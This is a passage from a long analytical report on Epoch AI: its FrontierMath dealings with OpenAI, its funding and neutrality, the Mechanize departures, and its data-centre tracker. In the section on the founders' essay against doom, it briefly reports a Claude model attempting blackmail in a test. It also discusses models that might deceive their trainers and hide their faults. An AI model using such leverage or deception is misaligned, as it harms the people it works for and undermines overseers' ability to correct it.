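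If OpenAI's models had gained an unfair advantage from this access, they should do better on problems whose solutions the company has. The table compares results from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*:

| OpenAI model and test | Problems with solutions known to OpenAI | Held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
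| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, both models did much better on the problems OpenAI had not seen, the opposite of what cheating would produce, though those problems may have been easier. On Tiers 1–3, scores were lower on the held-out problems, as cheating would produce, but Epoch found that the gap was not statistically significant. The gap was ten percentage points, and with only 53 held-out problems, a gap of about eight points in either direction would be unremarkable. Because OpenAI has all the Tiers 1–3 questions, the comparison would also miss any benefit from having studied them.

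On 11 May 2026, Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. The share was higher after people checked the problems. On 12 June, Epoch released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of them. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. OpenAI is listed as the client for a "FrontierMath Data Audit" in 2026, so it probably paid for at least part of this work.

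The errors make every earlier score less reliable, including o3's 25% and the comparisons in the table. If the official answer to a problem was wrong, a model that solved it correctly got no credit. Before the correction, GPT-5.4 Pro held the record with 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of Epoch's capabilities index.

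Epoch has kept its promise about access with FrontierMath: Open Problems. The problems are public, and any company can pay to use the software that checks solutions. Epoch has committed to offering everyone access on the same terms, with no exclusive deals. OpenAI is a paying customer here too, but it no longer gets anything its competitors cannot buy.

### Depending on a client instead of a donor

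A client's influence depends more on the terms of its contract than on its share of the budget. Open Philanthropy gave Epoch several times as much as OpenAI can have paid in 2024 and 2025, but its published grants include no terms about owning Epoch's results or keeping the relationship secret. OpenAI obtained ownership of results, privileged access and, for a time, control over what Epoch could tell the public.

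Epoch had to agree terms with OpenAI before it had the money to create the full FrontierMath benchmark. For Open Problems, a grant from Schmidt Sciences covered the pilot, so Epoch could create the benchmark first and sell access afterwards.

Epoch would have needed about $12.7 million more from clients to replace Open Philanthropy's funding in those two years. That is roughly four times the estimate above of the most that clients could have paid. Much of the money would probably have had to come from AI developers, which already account for nearly half of the listed engagements.

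## Epoch's neutrality and the dispute over Mechanize

Epoch takes money from donors who worry about advanced AI and from companies that are building it, and it says it takes neither side. That position became harder to maintain in April 2025, when one of its founders and several colleagues left for Mechanize, a new company that wants to automate all work. People in the AI safety community accused them of betraying the donors who had paid for their research.

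### What Epoch means by neutral

Epoch AI does not lobby or recommend policies. Its staff disagree about whether progress in AI is good for the world, so Epoch has no official view and calls itself "decidedly neutral" on the question. It encourages employees to give their own opinions in public.

Epoch's neutrality concerns its purposes more than its effects. It will take on a project that speeds up or slows down AI, as long as the main aim is to improve public understanding. It accepts that much of its research may help developers, citing FrontierMath, its studies of what could slow AI's growth, and its work on scaling laws, which are formulas for how a model improves with more compute and data. For example, a developer who learns from one of the studies on AI's growth that electricity will run short before chips would know to secure electricity first.

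The policy also assumes that people will "make better decisions on average" if they collectively know more about AI, as Sevilla wrote in a statement Epoch AI published in June 2025. A reader on LessWrong replied that Epoch's own staff were a reason to doubt this, because they knew far more about AI than most people and three of them had just made what the reader considered an incredibly bad decision. Three people can't refute a claim about averages, but better information mainly helps people get what they want, and people want very different things from AI.

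Epoch's purpose was narrower in 2022, when the founders wanted to inform grantmakers, policy-makers and technical researchers about the arrival of transformative AI. By June 2025 Sevilla was writing about society's understanding of AI in general, and he listed policy experts, journalists and AI developers among the intended readers, but no longer grantmakers. Neither version of the mission included making AI safe, but the explicit refusal to take sides was new in 2025. Perhaps nobody had asked the founders which side they were on in 2022, when they were mostly addressing people who already agreed on the need to prepare for transformative AI.

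Epoch also has a financial interest in AI's success, because it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares within a diversified portfolio. It justifies this as a kind of hedge, since the shares should rise if AI advances quickly, giving Epoch more to spend when its work matters most. But Epoch also forecasts demand for chips, so it gains when investors believe a high forecast. The conflict may be small, since any fund that tracks the American stock market holds plenty of Nvidia and Google. Readers can't check this, though, because Epoch discloses neither the amount it invests nor the companies.

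### The worry about publishing

Some people in effective altruism had doubts about this kind of research from the start. When the founders announced Epoch on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022, a reader asked how they decided what to study and how to present it. The reader thought forecasts of transformative AI could be extremely useful, but that getting many people excited about scaling up models could do harm. The Economist had just covered the group's work under the title "The blessings of scale".

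Sevilla replied that talk about scaling was unlikely to make big companies invest much more, because they already had huge incentives to do so, and that people who cared about AI safety would benefit from the best guesses of those who had studied the subject longest. He wished that researchers elsewhere thought more about how a publication might cause harm, but he thought that effective altruism, and AI safety in particular, had become too cautious and that "we would benefit" from more openness. In 2022, as his "we" shows, Epoch's director was arguing with the community as a member of it.

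To handle such worries, Epoch had staff announce internally when they intended to publish something, and colleagues could object. Sevilla recalled three long conversations about particular pieces of work, none of which led to a substantive change. But he also recalled at least three occasions when Epoch had dropped a project or cut information from an article, for reasons such as not wanting to draw attention to a topic.

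So Epoch exercised most of its caution before a text was finished, where outsiders could not see it. That caution is also in some tension with the later position. An organisation that holds back a topic because publicity might speed up AI is, in that case, treating faster progress as undesirable. Sevilla did not say this was always the reason, and some topics are dangerous for other reasons. In 2025 he committed Epoch to "always sharing what the data says". The two statements are compatible, since an organisation can avoid one subject and still report honestly on the rest, but the emphasis had changed considerably.

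### A company to automate the economy

The founders of Mechanize, which launched in mid-April 2025, were Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, and the researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. Sevilla later said that Besiroglu "and three other employees" left to create it, so at least one more person, whom he did not name, went too. Dyos (2025) reported in the Fortune article *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that Barnett had already left Epoch, while Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay for "another month or so", which meant that two founders of an AI company would still be working at a nonprofit that tests AI companies' models.

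Mechanize's founders said they wanted to "enable the full automation of the economy". They estimated the size of the market from total wages, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. Besiroglu expected automation to raise pay, because people would move into roles where they complement AI. If wages fell instead, he said, people would still have rents, dividends and government welfare.

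One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum disputed that second answer, arguing that trading with people is more profitable than taking what they have in large part because their labour is valuable. If their labour lost its value, they would lose that protection, and welfare payments would depend on the goodwill of whoever controls the machines.

Mechanize builds simulated workplaces in which other companies train their AI models, starting with software development, as The Decoder describes in *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*. It does not build models itself. In its job advertisement *Junior Software Engineer*, online until April 2026, the company told applicants they would create these environments "to sell to the leading AI labs".

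Such an environment has two main parts, a task and an automatic grader. Suppose the task is to fix a bug in a large program. A model makes 16 attempts, the grader runs the program's tests on each, and three attempts pass. Training then makes the model more likely to act as it did in those three. Repeating this over thousands of tasks makes the model a better programmer.

Like an environment, a benchmark consists of tasks and a grader. A benchmark's makers publish the score, while a developer feeds an environment's score back into training. People who can write hard tasks with reliable graders can therefore make either one. By June 2025 Epoch had run pilots for benchmarks on software engineering and remote work. This was very close to the business its former staff had entered.

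### Sevilla's own views

Epoch reposted the Mechanize announcement and wished the founders luck, which some readers took as an endorsement. A few also mistakenly thought that Sevilla was leaving to join the company. He said he would continue as Epoch's director, but he agreed with the founders about more than the critics had expected.

On X, Sevilla set out his beliefs about AI. He thought AI was about as likely as not to automate nearly all of society's work by 2045, with large benefits by 2030. He was "not very concerned about violent AI takeover", but he worried about concentration of power and gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI takes over their roles in the economy and government. He put the chance that AI turns out bad for humanity on balance at 15%. He opposed export controls and wanted governments to treat AI as a general-purpose technology instead of a military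 one. On balance he supported faster development, so that people could benefit earlier.

A 15% chance that AI leaves humanity worse off is a serious risk. Sevilla differed from much of the AI safety community mainly over which dangers were likely and whether delay was worth the drawbacks. His worry about gradual disempowerment is hard to reconcile with Mechanize's aim, since a company that automated all work would remove much of the influence that people now have.

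He described the harm of delay in personal terms. He said he "selfishly" cared about himself, his friends and his family, and that for some older relatives it might matter a great deal whether explosive growth came in 10 years or 20. Even if waiting 100 years reduced the risk from 15% to 1%, he would not accept it, because nearly everyone he knew would be dead. He would seriously consider it if it cut the risk by a factor of 100. That would bring the risk down to 0.15%, less than one percentage point below the 1% he had just rejected, so he was evidently expressing an attitude rather than a calculated trade-off. He added that he did not think anyone faced such a choice, and that it was not his place to make it alone.

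Some effective altruists objected that impartiality, giving everyone's interests equal weight, is a core value of the movement. Others answered that very few effective altruists care as much about strangers as about their own parents. They added that Epoch could not help Sevilla's relatives without also helping other people, so his trade-off was between people alive today and people not yet born. One critic replied that this still left a bias, because people over 50 have more reason than the young to gamble on fast progress. On this view, anyone who decides on behalf of older relatives will accept more risk than the whole population would.

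In the same discussion, Sevilla wrote that he had helped start Epoch to get more evidence about AI and its risks. "As I learned more and the situation unfolded", he wrote, he had become more sceptical of those risks. He said he had tried to be open about this, though he had changed his mind often. He also said that his views were his own and that Epoch's staff held a range of views, which he considered important for working out what would happen.

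That last point has some merit, since forecasters who disagree are more likely to catch each other's mistakes. But a director's opinions matter more than a junior researcher's because a director chooses staff and projects. Sevilla, for instance, opposes export controls, a policy whose effects Epoch helps to measure when it estimates the computing power of Chinese data centres. Epoch's rules allow him to hold that view, but readers may wonder whether it affects the estimates.

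### The charge of betrayal

Holly Elmore, executive director of the campaign group PauseAI US, replied to Besiroglu's announcement, "You are a traitor", Dyos reported. Most of the criticism on the Effective Altruism Forum was milder but followed the same reasoning. Critics argued that donors had given Epoch money to help make AI safer, that its staff had used it to build up knowledge, skills and a reputation, and that some of them had broken the donors' trust by taking these to a company that would speed AI up.

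Several people replied that Epoch had never been a safety organisation. It studied what was happening in AI, and its mission did not mention reducing risk. One listener had recently heard three Epoch-related podcasts. In the first, Sevilla, Besiroglu and Erdil placed themselves somewhere between academics, who had good models but did not take advanced AI seriously, and the AI safety community, which took advanced AI seriously but lacked good models. In another, Barnett and Erdil seemed to the listener close to laughing at the traditional arguments for AI risk.

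However, Open Philanthropy classified its grants to Epoch under risks from advanced AI. Epoch also raised money on the Effective Altruism Forum in early 2023 and advertised jobs there as late as December 2024, without warning readers that its leaders might not share their concerns. A donor in 2023 could reasonably have assumed that they did. One critic first wrote that the funders had wanted to slow AI down, then corrected this to say they had wanted to understand AI's progress to make it safer. The corrected version is more plausible, but it still describes what donors hoped for, and Epoch had promised them only research.

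Donors got that research. Epoch published its databases and forecasts, which are no less accurate because some of the people who made them left. Donors who were funding only the research therefore have no complaint. Some probably meant to support the researchers too, since a grant to a young organisation is partly an investment in people who may stay in the field for decades. On that view, donors did lose something when those researchers left, though nobody had guaranteed that they would stay.

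Barnett denied on the forum that there had been any misuse. He wrote that Mechanize was a new company with separate funding and did not plan on "meaningfully making use of" benchmarks, datasets or tools from his previous jobs. One critic found "meaningfully" too vague to settle the matter. Barnett replied that nobody had produced any evidence against him and that it was "cult-like" to treat an accusation as credible after a clear denial. He later conceded that this phrase had probably made things worse.

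He was right about the evidence. But his denial covered only files, not know-how, which nobody can leave behind with a former employer. Besiroglu had overseen benchmarks at Epoch and just co-written an economic model of automation. Some of that work very likely helped him found a company that sells tests and training tasks in order to automate the economy.

Some people on the forum thought fears that Mechanize would speed up dangerous AI were out of proportion, since many start-ups announce wild ambitions and most fail. One of Mechanize's investors wrote that economically useful AI was much less worrying than the "geniuses in a data center" that the big AI companies were aiming for. Critics doubted that anyone could build the first without hastening the second. Mechanize's choice of software as its first target supports the critics, because AI research consists largely of writing and running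 software, so a model that programs better can also give researchers more help in designing its successor.

Barnett considered it absurd that an employee should have to follow past funders' wishes forever. As far as he knew, the grant that had paid his salary contained no condition about slowing AI down. He had also long been open about his unusual opinions, as even some critics acknowledged, so a funder who minded could have asked Epoch about him. That defence works less well for Besiroglu, who as a co-founder had helped present Epoch to its donors.

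A commenter who was inclined to clear Barnett of wrongdoing still thought Barnett's defense was too easy. An obligation can exist without lasting forever. Many governments bar officials from certain private jobs for a year or two after they leave, partly to prevent even the appearance of wrongdoing. Similarly, a lawyer might spend several years at an environmental charity, learning the trade and building a reputation, and then go straight to a logging company for far more money. The lawyer would have broken no contract, but many of the charity's supporters would feel cheated.

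Another participant saw the reaction as peculiar to effective altruism. In most industries, people do not think a colleague who joins a competitor has betrayed anyone, but effective altruists tend to see the whole community as one team, so they experience a change of employer or opinion as desertion. If so, the label "traitor" reflected the critics' view of Epoch as part of that team as much as anything its staff had done.

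One argument against the founders holds even if they broke no promise and stole no data. Forecasting organisations need staff who disagree with each other, including people who doubt that AI is dangerous. If those people use what they learn to start AI companies, donors who fear faster progress will want Epoch and its peers to hire only people who share that fear, and the forecasts will get worse. The critic who made this case called it "burning the commons". It is a good argument about consequences, but the doubters would have to stay out of the AI industry, perhaps for years, to protect an arrangement based on a fear they don't share, and few would take the job on those terms.

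No one has shown that Epoch or the Mechanize founders broke a specific promise, so the accusation of betrayal is hard to sustain. But money from EA donors helped train and employ people who went on to speed up AI, and those donors can reasonably regret that.

### The proposal to return the money

One commenter asked whether Epoch should return unspent grants or pass them on to other organisations. In early 2023 Epoch had been raising money to last until September 2025. Donors might have given on the understanding that Epoch shared their concerns, and Epoch might have spent the money after its views changed. The commenter compared this to a progressive campaign group moving to the centre, and said such a group should not use progressives' donations to do so. The commenter thought the case against Epoch was weaker because any change had been smaller and donors had arguably received the forecasts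 they paid for.

Someone else asked how far such a rule would extend. 80,000 Hours, an EA charity that gives career advice, had decided to concentrate on AI, and nobody was suggesting that it refund donors who preferred its earlier range of subjects. If organisations owed their donors something every time they changed their minds, they would have a reason to hide what they had learned. That would be especially perverse for a research group, which exists partly to change people's minds, including those of its own staff.

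The sum in question was limited to the $4.5 million or so left for Epoch's work at the end of 2024, and donors had published no conditions about what the staff should believe. Open Philanthropy, the donor with the largest claim to a refund, made Epoch another large grant in April 2025, the month Mechanize launched. It may have agreed to that grant before the news broke, so its 2026 grants are stronger evidence that it was willing to keep funding Epoch after the launch.

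### The founders' case against doom

The founders also defended their work on its merits. If the case for catastrophe is wrong, automating work sooner brings its benefits sooner, and there is much less reason to feel betrayed. In November 2025, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu published *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that present training methods give AI models alien preferences, and that a model far more capable than people would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

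Barnett and his co-founders mainly object that the theory makes no testable predictions about existing models. Yudkowsky and Soares do offer examples of bad behaviour, such as a Claude model attempting blackmail in a test and xAI's Grok praising Hitler. The founders reply that these vices are rare and recognisably human, and are therefore poor evidence of alien minds.

They also reject the book's comparison with evolution, which produced human tastes that nobody could have predicted from the pressure to reproduce. Evolution can adjust only the genome, which contains little of what a brain comes to know, whereas training adjusts every parameter of a model directly. In that respect, training is more like how a child learns. A person raised in a culture that condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

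Finally, the founders argue that there will be a long period in which AI, like Microsoft today, is hard to control but can't take over the world. They expect engineers to find and fix problems during that period, as they have with each generation of language models. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that engineers will get only one try, because a powerful enough AI would prevent a second.

Readers of the forum's copy of the essay objected that sound reasoning can justify worry before there is any data, and that some behaviour, such as deceiving one's trainers, might appear only in models capable enough to do it well. They also argued that a superintelligence with ordinary human selfishness would be dangerous enough that it hardly matters whether its motives are alien.

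The point about deception weakens the essay's argument most. Engineers can correct only the faults they notice, so a model that hides its faults would still have them after the in-between period. The essay is more convincing as a case against near-certain doom than as a case for hurrying. It also responds to only one book, and Barnett and colleagues do not discuss concentration of power or gradual disempowerment. These were Sevilla's main worries, and full automation would make them more pressing.

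The essay suggests that its authors acted in good faith. They may be wrong that the fear of extinction is mistaken, but they openly said similar things while they were at Epoch and acted accordingly.

### What happened afterwards

Epoch did not condemn its former staff. In Epoch AI's June 2025 statement, Sevilla wrote that incubating companies was not Epoch's purpose, but it was natural for employees to grow in other directions. He gave Mechanize and Marius Hobbhahn's Apollo Research as examples of organisations with very different beliefs about what to do about AI. He said Epoch was happy to employ people who disagreed, and to "part ways" when it no longer made sense to work together.

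Sevilla also wrote that if staff wanted to make money from work they had done at Epoch, Epoch might negotiate a deal "at a fair price". This partly answered a critic who had wondered whether Mechanize would have to pay to use Epoch's benchmarks. A fair price would keep the nonprofit from giving away its assets, but it would not reassure anyone who objected to the use itself. Sevilla did not say whether Mechanize had made or needed such a deal.

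In April 2026, Mechanize raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million, according to *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal Ifeng (凤凰网). Mechanize's investors included Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and Nat Friedman, who had earlier paid for the FrontierMath pilot. In May, the company released GBA Eval, a test in which an AI agent has 24 hours to write a working emulator of the Game Boy Advance handheld games console from scratch.

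SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) reports that by August, Google was in talks to pay around $1.5 billion to license Mechanize's technology and hire some of its staff. Google's coding agents had a reputation for being worse than Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and it wanted Mechanize's help. Mechanize had about 35 people, according to Dina's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026), so the price under discussion came to more than $40 million per person.

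The deal was complete by mid-September, according to *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a report on the Chinese portal Sina (新浪网) that relays Business Insider. Besiroglu had joined Google DeepMind in August, and more than a dozen Mechanize engineers reportedly moved there too. Mechanize continues under a new chief executive, surnamed Assadi. Hiring a start-up's people and licensing its technology, instead of buying the company, lets a large firm avoid the antitrust review that a merger would bring. The final price Google paid is unclear.

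People who were unconcerned about Mechanize in 2025 because most start-ups fail were wrong about this one, at least commercially. A leading AI developer thought Mechanize's people could improve its models, as several critics had feared. How much the deal will speed up AI progress is less clear. Google was trying to catch up with its rivals in coding, so the deal may affect which company leads more than how advanced the best models are, though a closer race could push all the companies to move faster.

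It also means that when Epoch's staff test Google's models, they may now have to judge products that their former associate director helped to make.

### Disagreement is not independence

The quarrel shows disagreement, but it does not prove that Epoch has left effective altruism. Epoch's director disagrees publicly with many people in the AI safety community, its former staff have done something that many of them deplore, and some critics concluded that they had misunderstood what kind of organisation Epoch was. Epoch's independence depends on whether it could carry on if the people it disagrees with withdrew their support.

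People in and around effective altruism also often disagree with one another. In a discussion on LessWrong, a Google DeepMind employee who was partly motivated by reducing the risk of catastrophe thought that Sevilla sincerely shared that aim but differed about how to pursue it. Another participant concluded from the same posts that such risks were not among Sevilla's main reasons for running Epoch. A third suggested that both had missed the point, since Epoch seemed to work from a simple belief that AI matters and that people should know more about it, without a detailed plan for what that knowledge would achieve. This last reading fits Epoch's own statements best, and people can hold that belief whether or not they are effective altruists.

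Open Philanthropy, Epoch's main funder, made further grants to it despite the disagreement. Over 2024 and 2025, Epoch spent about $8 million, while clients and all other donors together supplied about $4.6 million. If Open Philanthropy had sided with the critics in the spring of 2025 and stopped its funding, Epoch could have kept its opinions, but it would have had to find new money quickly or lay off many of its staff.

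## Who reads and uses Epoch's work

Nearly a million people used Epoch's website in 2025, and most visitors have probably never heard of the quarrel over Mechanize. Epoch's figures have appeared in Federal Reserve research, a bank's client briefing and the property trade press. Its readership extends far beyond the effective altruism movement, which provides most of its funding.

Evidence that people read and use Epoch's work varies in strength. A page view shows only that someone saw it. A citation shows that an author found it worth repeating, though perhaps only for a chart. A decision based on the work is stronger evidence. The evidence is strongest when people who disagree about AI rely on the same figures, because each side has a reason to attack numbers that help the other.

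### Visitors and mentions

Epoch AI published its reach for 2024 in that year's impact report, and Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026) gives the next year's figures:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth according to Epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active website users | 229,000 | 987,000 | 4.3 times |
| Other sites linking to Epoch's | 1,700 | 6,700 | 4 times |
| Newsletter subscribers | over 3,500 | 10,300 | 2.8 times |
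| LinkedIn followers | over 3,500 | 7,500 | 2 times |
| Twitter followers | over 16,000 | 31,000 | 2 times |
| "Notable mentions" in media and reports | over 200 | 107 | 2 times |

The number of website users had already more than tripled in 2024, from about 63,000 the year before. Such counts tend to overstate readership, since someone who visits on a phone and a laptop may count twice, and someone who leaves after ten seconds still counts. The newsletter had only one subscriber for every 96 website users. The most visited page in 2025 was the benchmarking hub, which compares AI models, so many visitors may have wanted to know which model was best and never looked at a forecast.

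The figures in the last row of the table are inconsistent. If 107 mentions were twice the 2024 figure, Epoch would have had about 53 in 2024, but at the time it reported more than 200. Perhaps it adopted a stricter definition of "notable" and recounted the earlier year. Epoch has not explained the discrepancy, so the two numbers don't show whether press coverage rose or fell.

Epoch published its 2025 totals in January 2026 and will probably publish comparable totals for 2026 in January 2027. Until then, the best evidence about 2026 is how particular readers have used its work.

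### What official bodies took from Epoch

Economists at the US Federal Reserve have used Epoch's data in at least two research notes. *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (Haag, 2025) compared how well placed countries were to develop AI. Using Epoch's data on AI supercomputers, Haag wrote that the United States controlled an estimated 74% of the world's high-end AI compute, China 14% and the European Union 4.8%.

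According to a note under the chart, the data cover only 10–20% of the world total, so the percentages are shares of the machines Epoch had found. If Epoch had missed more Chinese machines than American ones, the American share would be too high. Haag warned in an appendix that figures for high-end Chinese compute are unreliable because of secrecy and chip smuggling.

Epoch later approached the question differently, by tracking where chips were imported. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in the November issue of *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute had gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. These shares are close to Haag's figures, which suggests that the small sample was not badly misleading. But both estimates come from Epoch, and smuggling could distort either. A month earlier, Stewart had described in the same newsletter trade data suggesting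 that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia.

In the second note, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) proposed a set of public indicators for following AI's effect on the economy. Many come from official agencies such as the Census Bureau, but for the cost of AI chips they used Epoch's data on the price of a unit of computing speed and of memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can move data). Falling chip costs come early in their account because AI has to become cheap enough to use before it can spread through firms and raise productivity. They recommended that other researchers keep following these indicators, which gives Epoch a more lasting role than in the first note, almost that of a statistical agency. Still, both are research notes by staff, and neither shows that Epoch's data affected an interest rate.

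Epoch also lists *Energy and AI*, a 2025 report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), among its notable mentions. Its chapter *Understanding the energy-AI nexus* charts the falling cost of computation and the training compute of "notable" AI models. Epoch is the likely source of the second chart, since it keeps a database of notable models and their training compute. The IEA used these trends to explain why the energy industry needed to pay attention to AI.

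Epoch itself is the source for several other official uses of its work. In December 2024 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises the US Congress on the budget, released its first report on AI, commissioned by the House Budget Committee (2024). According to Epoch AI, the report discussed Epoch's study of whether training compute could keep growing until 2030. The committee described the CBO's analysis as qualitative, so Epoch's forecast probably didn't change a budget estimate.

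Epoch AI also wrote that the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls on chips, had cited Epoch's data, as had Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella and Google chief executive Sundar Pichai. It said it had contributed to the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, a research review written for governments. Contributing to a report is a closer involvement than being cited in it, but it doesn't show which of the report's conclusions depended on Epoch.

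Epoch's numbers can also reach readers at second or third hand. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a briefing from the Japanese bank MUFG, credits Epoch and Stanford's AI Index for a chart of AI models by region. The bank wrote that the number of "new" American models had grown nearly sevenfold since 2018, to almost 2,000 in 2025, and the number of Chinese ones 22-fold. But according to the chart's title, the figures are cumulative. If so, the 2,000 is a total over many years, and a reader could easily mistake it for the number of models that appeared in 2025.

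### The data-centre tracker

Since November 2025, Epoch has used satellite images and public documents to track the construction of the largest AI data centres. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* names the public, researchers, policymakers and investors as the intended readers. Epoch released everything for free at launch, including satellite images it had commissioned (Epoch AI, 2025). Coefficient Giving later made a grant for the work.

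Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how a site gets into the database. For example, Epoch first learned from the New York Times that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi. Its researchers then searched satellite images of Madison County, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised buildings like those at a known Amazon site in Indiana.

A data centre can look like a warehouse from above. Epoch tells them apart by the cooling equipment on or around the building, the rows of backup generators and the electrical substation nearby. It then looks for permits. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a builder normally needs an air quality permit, and the application may list every generator and the number of buildings planned. The generators' total power is often a good guide to the site's peak demand, but at some of the largest sites it is much lower than that demand.

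Cooling equipment provides another estimate, since the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a formula that predicts a unit's capacity from visible features, such as the number and width of its fans. It then calculates:

power for computing = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed how much water the towers could handle, which converts to a cooling capacity of about 212 MW.

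Next, Epoch works out which chips the building probably contains, from the owner's known purchases and the date the building opened. Suppose a site has 100 MW for computing and its chips draw 1,200 watts each. Epoch multiplies the power per chip by 1.74 to allow for everything else in the servers and the computer halls:

100,000,000 watts ÷ (1,200 × 1.74) ≈ 48,000 chips

If each chip is as fast as 2.5 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, the site has the capacity of about 120,000 H100s. Epoch measures capacity in H100s to compare sites with different hardware.

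Each step adds uncertainty. Epoch expects its estimate of a site's computing power, in watts, to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time, which is between 71 and 140 MW for an estimate of 100 MW. Where Epoch had other figures to compare with, the cooling formula's results were 77% to 118% of those figures. But Epoch had used the same figures to adjust the formula, so it will probably do somewhat worse at new sites.

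Where it can, Epoch compares several kinds of evidence. For the power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, it had six sources, with figures from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch's researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which they realised was unrealistic for a building of that size. The formula doesn't work for standard Amazon buildings because they have no obvious fans outside, even though a single building can hold tens of thousands of chips.

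404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quoted Epoch AI's estimate that its data center tracker covered 15% of the AI compute delivered worldwide as of November 2025. By 3 December 2026, Epoch put the share at 46%, with a 90% range from 30% to 79%. According to Epoch's *Data centers*, the 96 sites have 15.1 GW of power capacity for computing, or 19.6 GW with cooling and other equipment, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 GW.

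### Who picked up the tracker

Trade journalists soon began using the tracker. In January, GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) introduced it to commercial property readers, with details such as how long the sites take to build. In August, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), a story in the Taiwanese technology newspaper Digitimes, was based on Epoch's July figures. By then, Epoch had found more than 60 very large sites, in operation or under construction, and estimated that they held about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute.

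Liang's headline also reported that China had only three sites in the "global top 60". That count partly reflects where Epoch had looked. The database still consists mostly of American sites, although Epoch accepts smaller ones abroad to make its coverage more balanced. Epoch's other estimates do show China with far less AI compute than the United States, but a count of known sites is a poor way to measure the gap.

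A study of a single site avoids this problem. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) used satellite images and public sources to examine one of China's largest data centres. Cottier and Bye estimated that the site had up to 286 MW for AI computing but only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the record holder in Memphis. They expected it to stay far behind until at least 2028. Huawei's chips lag behind Nvidia's in performance and efficiency, so the gap in computing is much wider than the gap in electricity.

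Epoch can also use the tracker to test its own forecasts. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* includes a September 2026 finding that the power capacity of the largest AI data centre had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. That is growth of about 2.3 times a year, near the bottom of the range of 2.2 to 2.9 times that Epoch and EPRI had forecast for the largest training runs. The comparison is approximate because a data centre may do other work besides a single training run.

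The Federation of American Scientists objected in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* that Epoch's published method did not detail how to analyse the images. Epoch's current explanation illustrates how to recognise cooling units, generators and substations, though an outsider would still need practice to repeat the work. The Federation also pointed out that the research company SemiAnalysis sells a similar model privately, so the public can't inspect it.

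Epoch and SemiAnalysis don't always agree. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* noted that Epoch expected Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, to be the first to reach one gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. Rankings depend heavily on the measure used. In Epoch's current figures, New Carlisle leads in power, with 1,037 MW against 946 MW for Colossus 2, but Colossus 2 leads in computing, with the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s against 818,000. Colossus 2 gets about 50% more computing per megawatt.

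Companies that want more than the free tracker provides can pay Epoch AI to monitor particular sites, including sites that aren't in the database, according to Epoch's *Work with our experts*. The tracker also advertises this service, so Epoch now has a commercial reason to keep the tracker accurate, in addition to a donor's grant.

### The compute thresholds

If Epoch's data had helped to set the thresholds in AI regulation, that would be a much stronger sign of influence. The AI Act has a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models above 10²⁶ FLOP until President Trump revoked it. Epoch's founders had been publishing estimates of training compute since early 2022, so lawmakers could have used those estimates to see which models a given threshold would cover.

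That makes the influence possible but doesn't establish it. Lawmakers could have taken the same information from the developers or from other researchers. Epoch claims no credit for either number in its impact reports for 2024 and 2025, although it lists less important achievements in both. The study that Sevilla and Lennart Heim co-wrote for the European Commission's research centre came out in 2025, too late to affect the EU's original choice. Showing that Epoch influenced either threshold would require a drafting document or an official's account that connects the number to Epoch's data.

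Epoch's role is clearer after a threshold becomes law, when someone has to estimate how much compute each new model took and how many models will exceed the threshold next year. Epoch has advised the EU AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules for such models, but the content of that advice is private.

### Ten testimonials

The best evidence that people use Epoch's work in decisions comes from ten testimonials in Epoch AI's report on 2025. Epoch had asked people in its audience how its research supported their work that year:

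| Person | Employer | Employer's tie to Epoch or its main donor | Use of Epoch's work |
|---|---|---|---|
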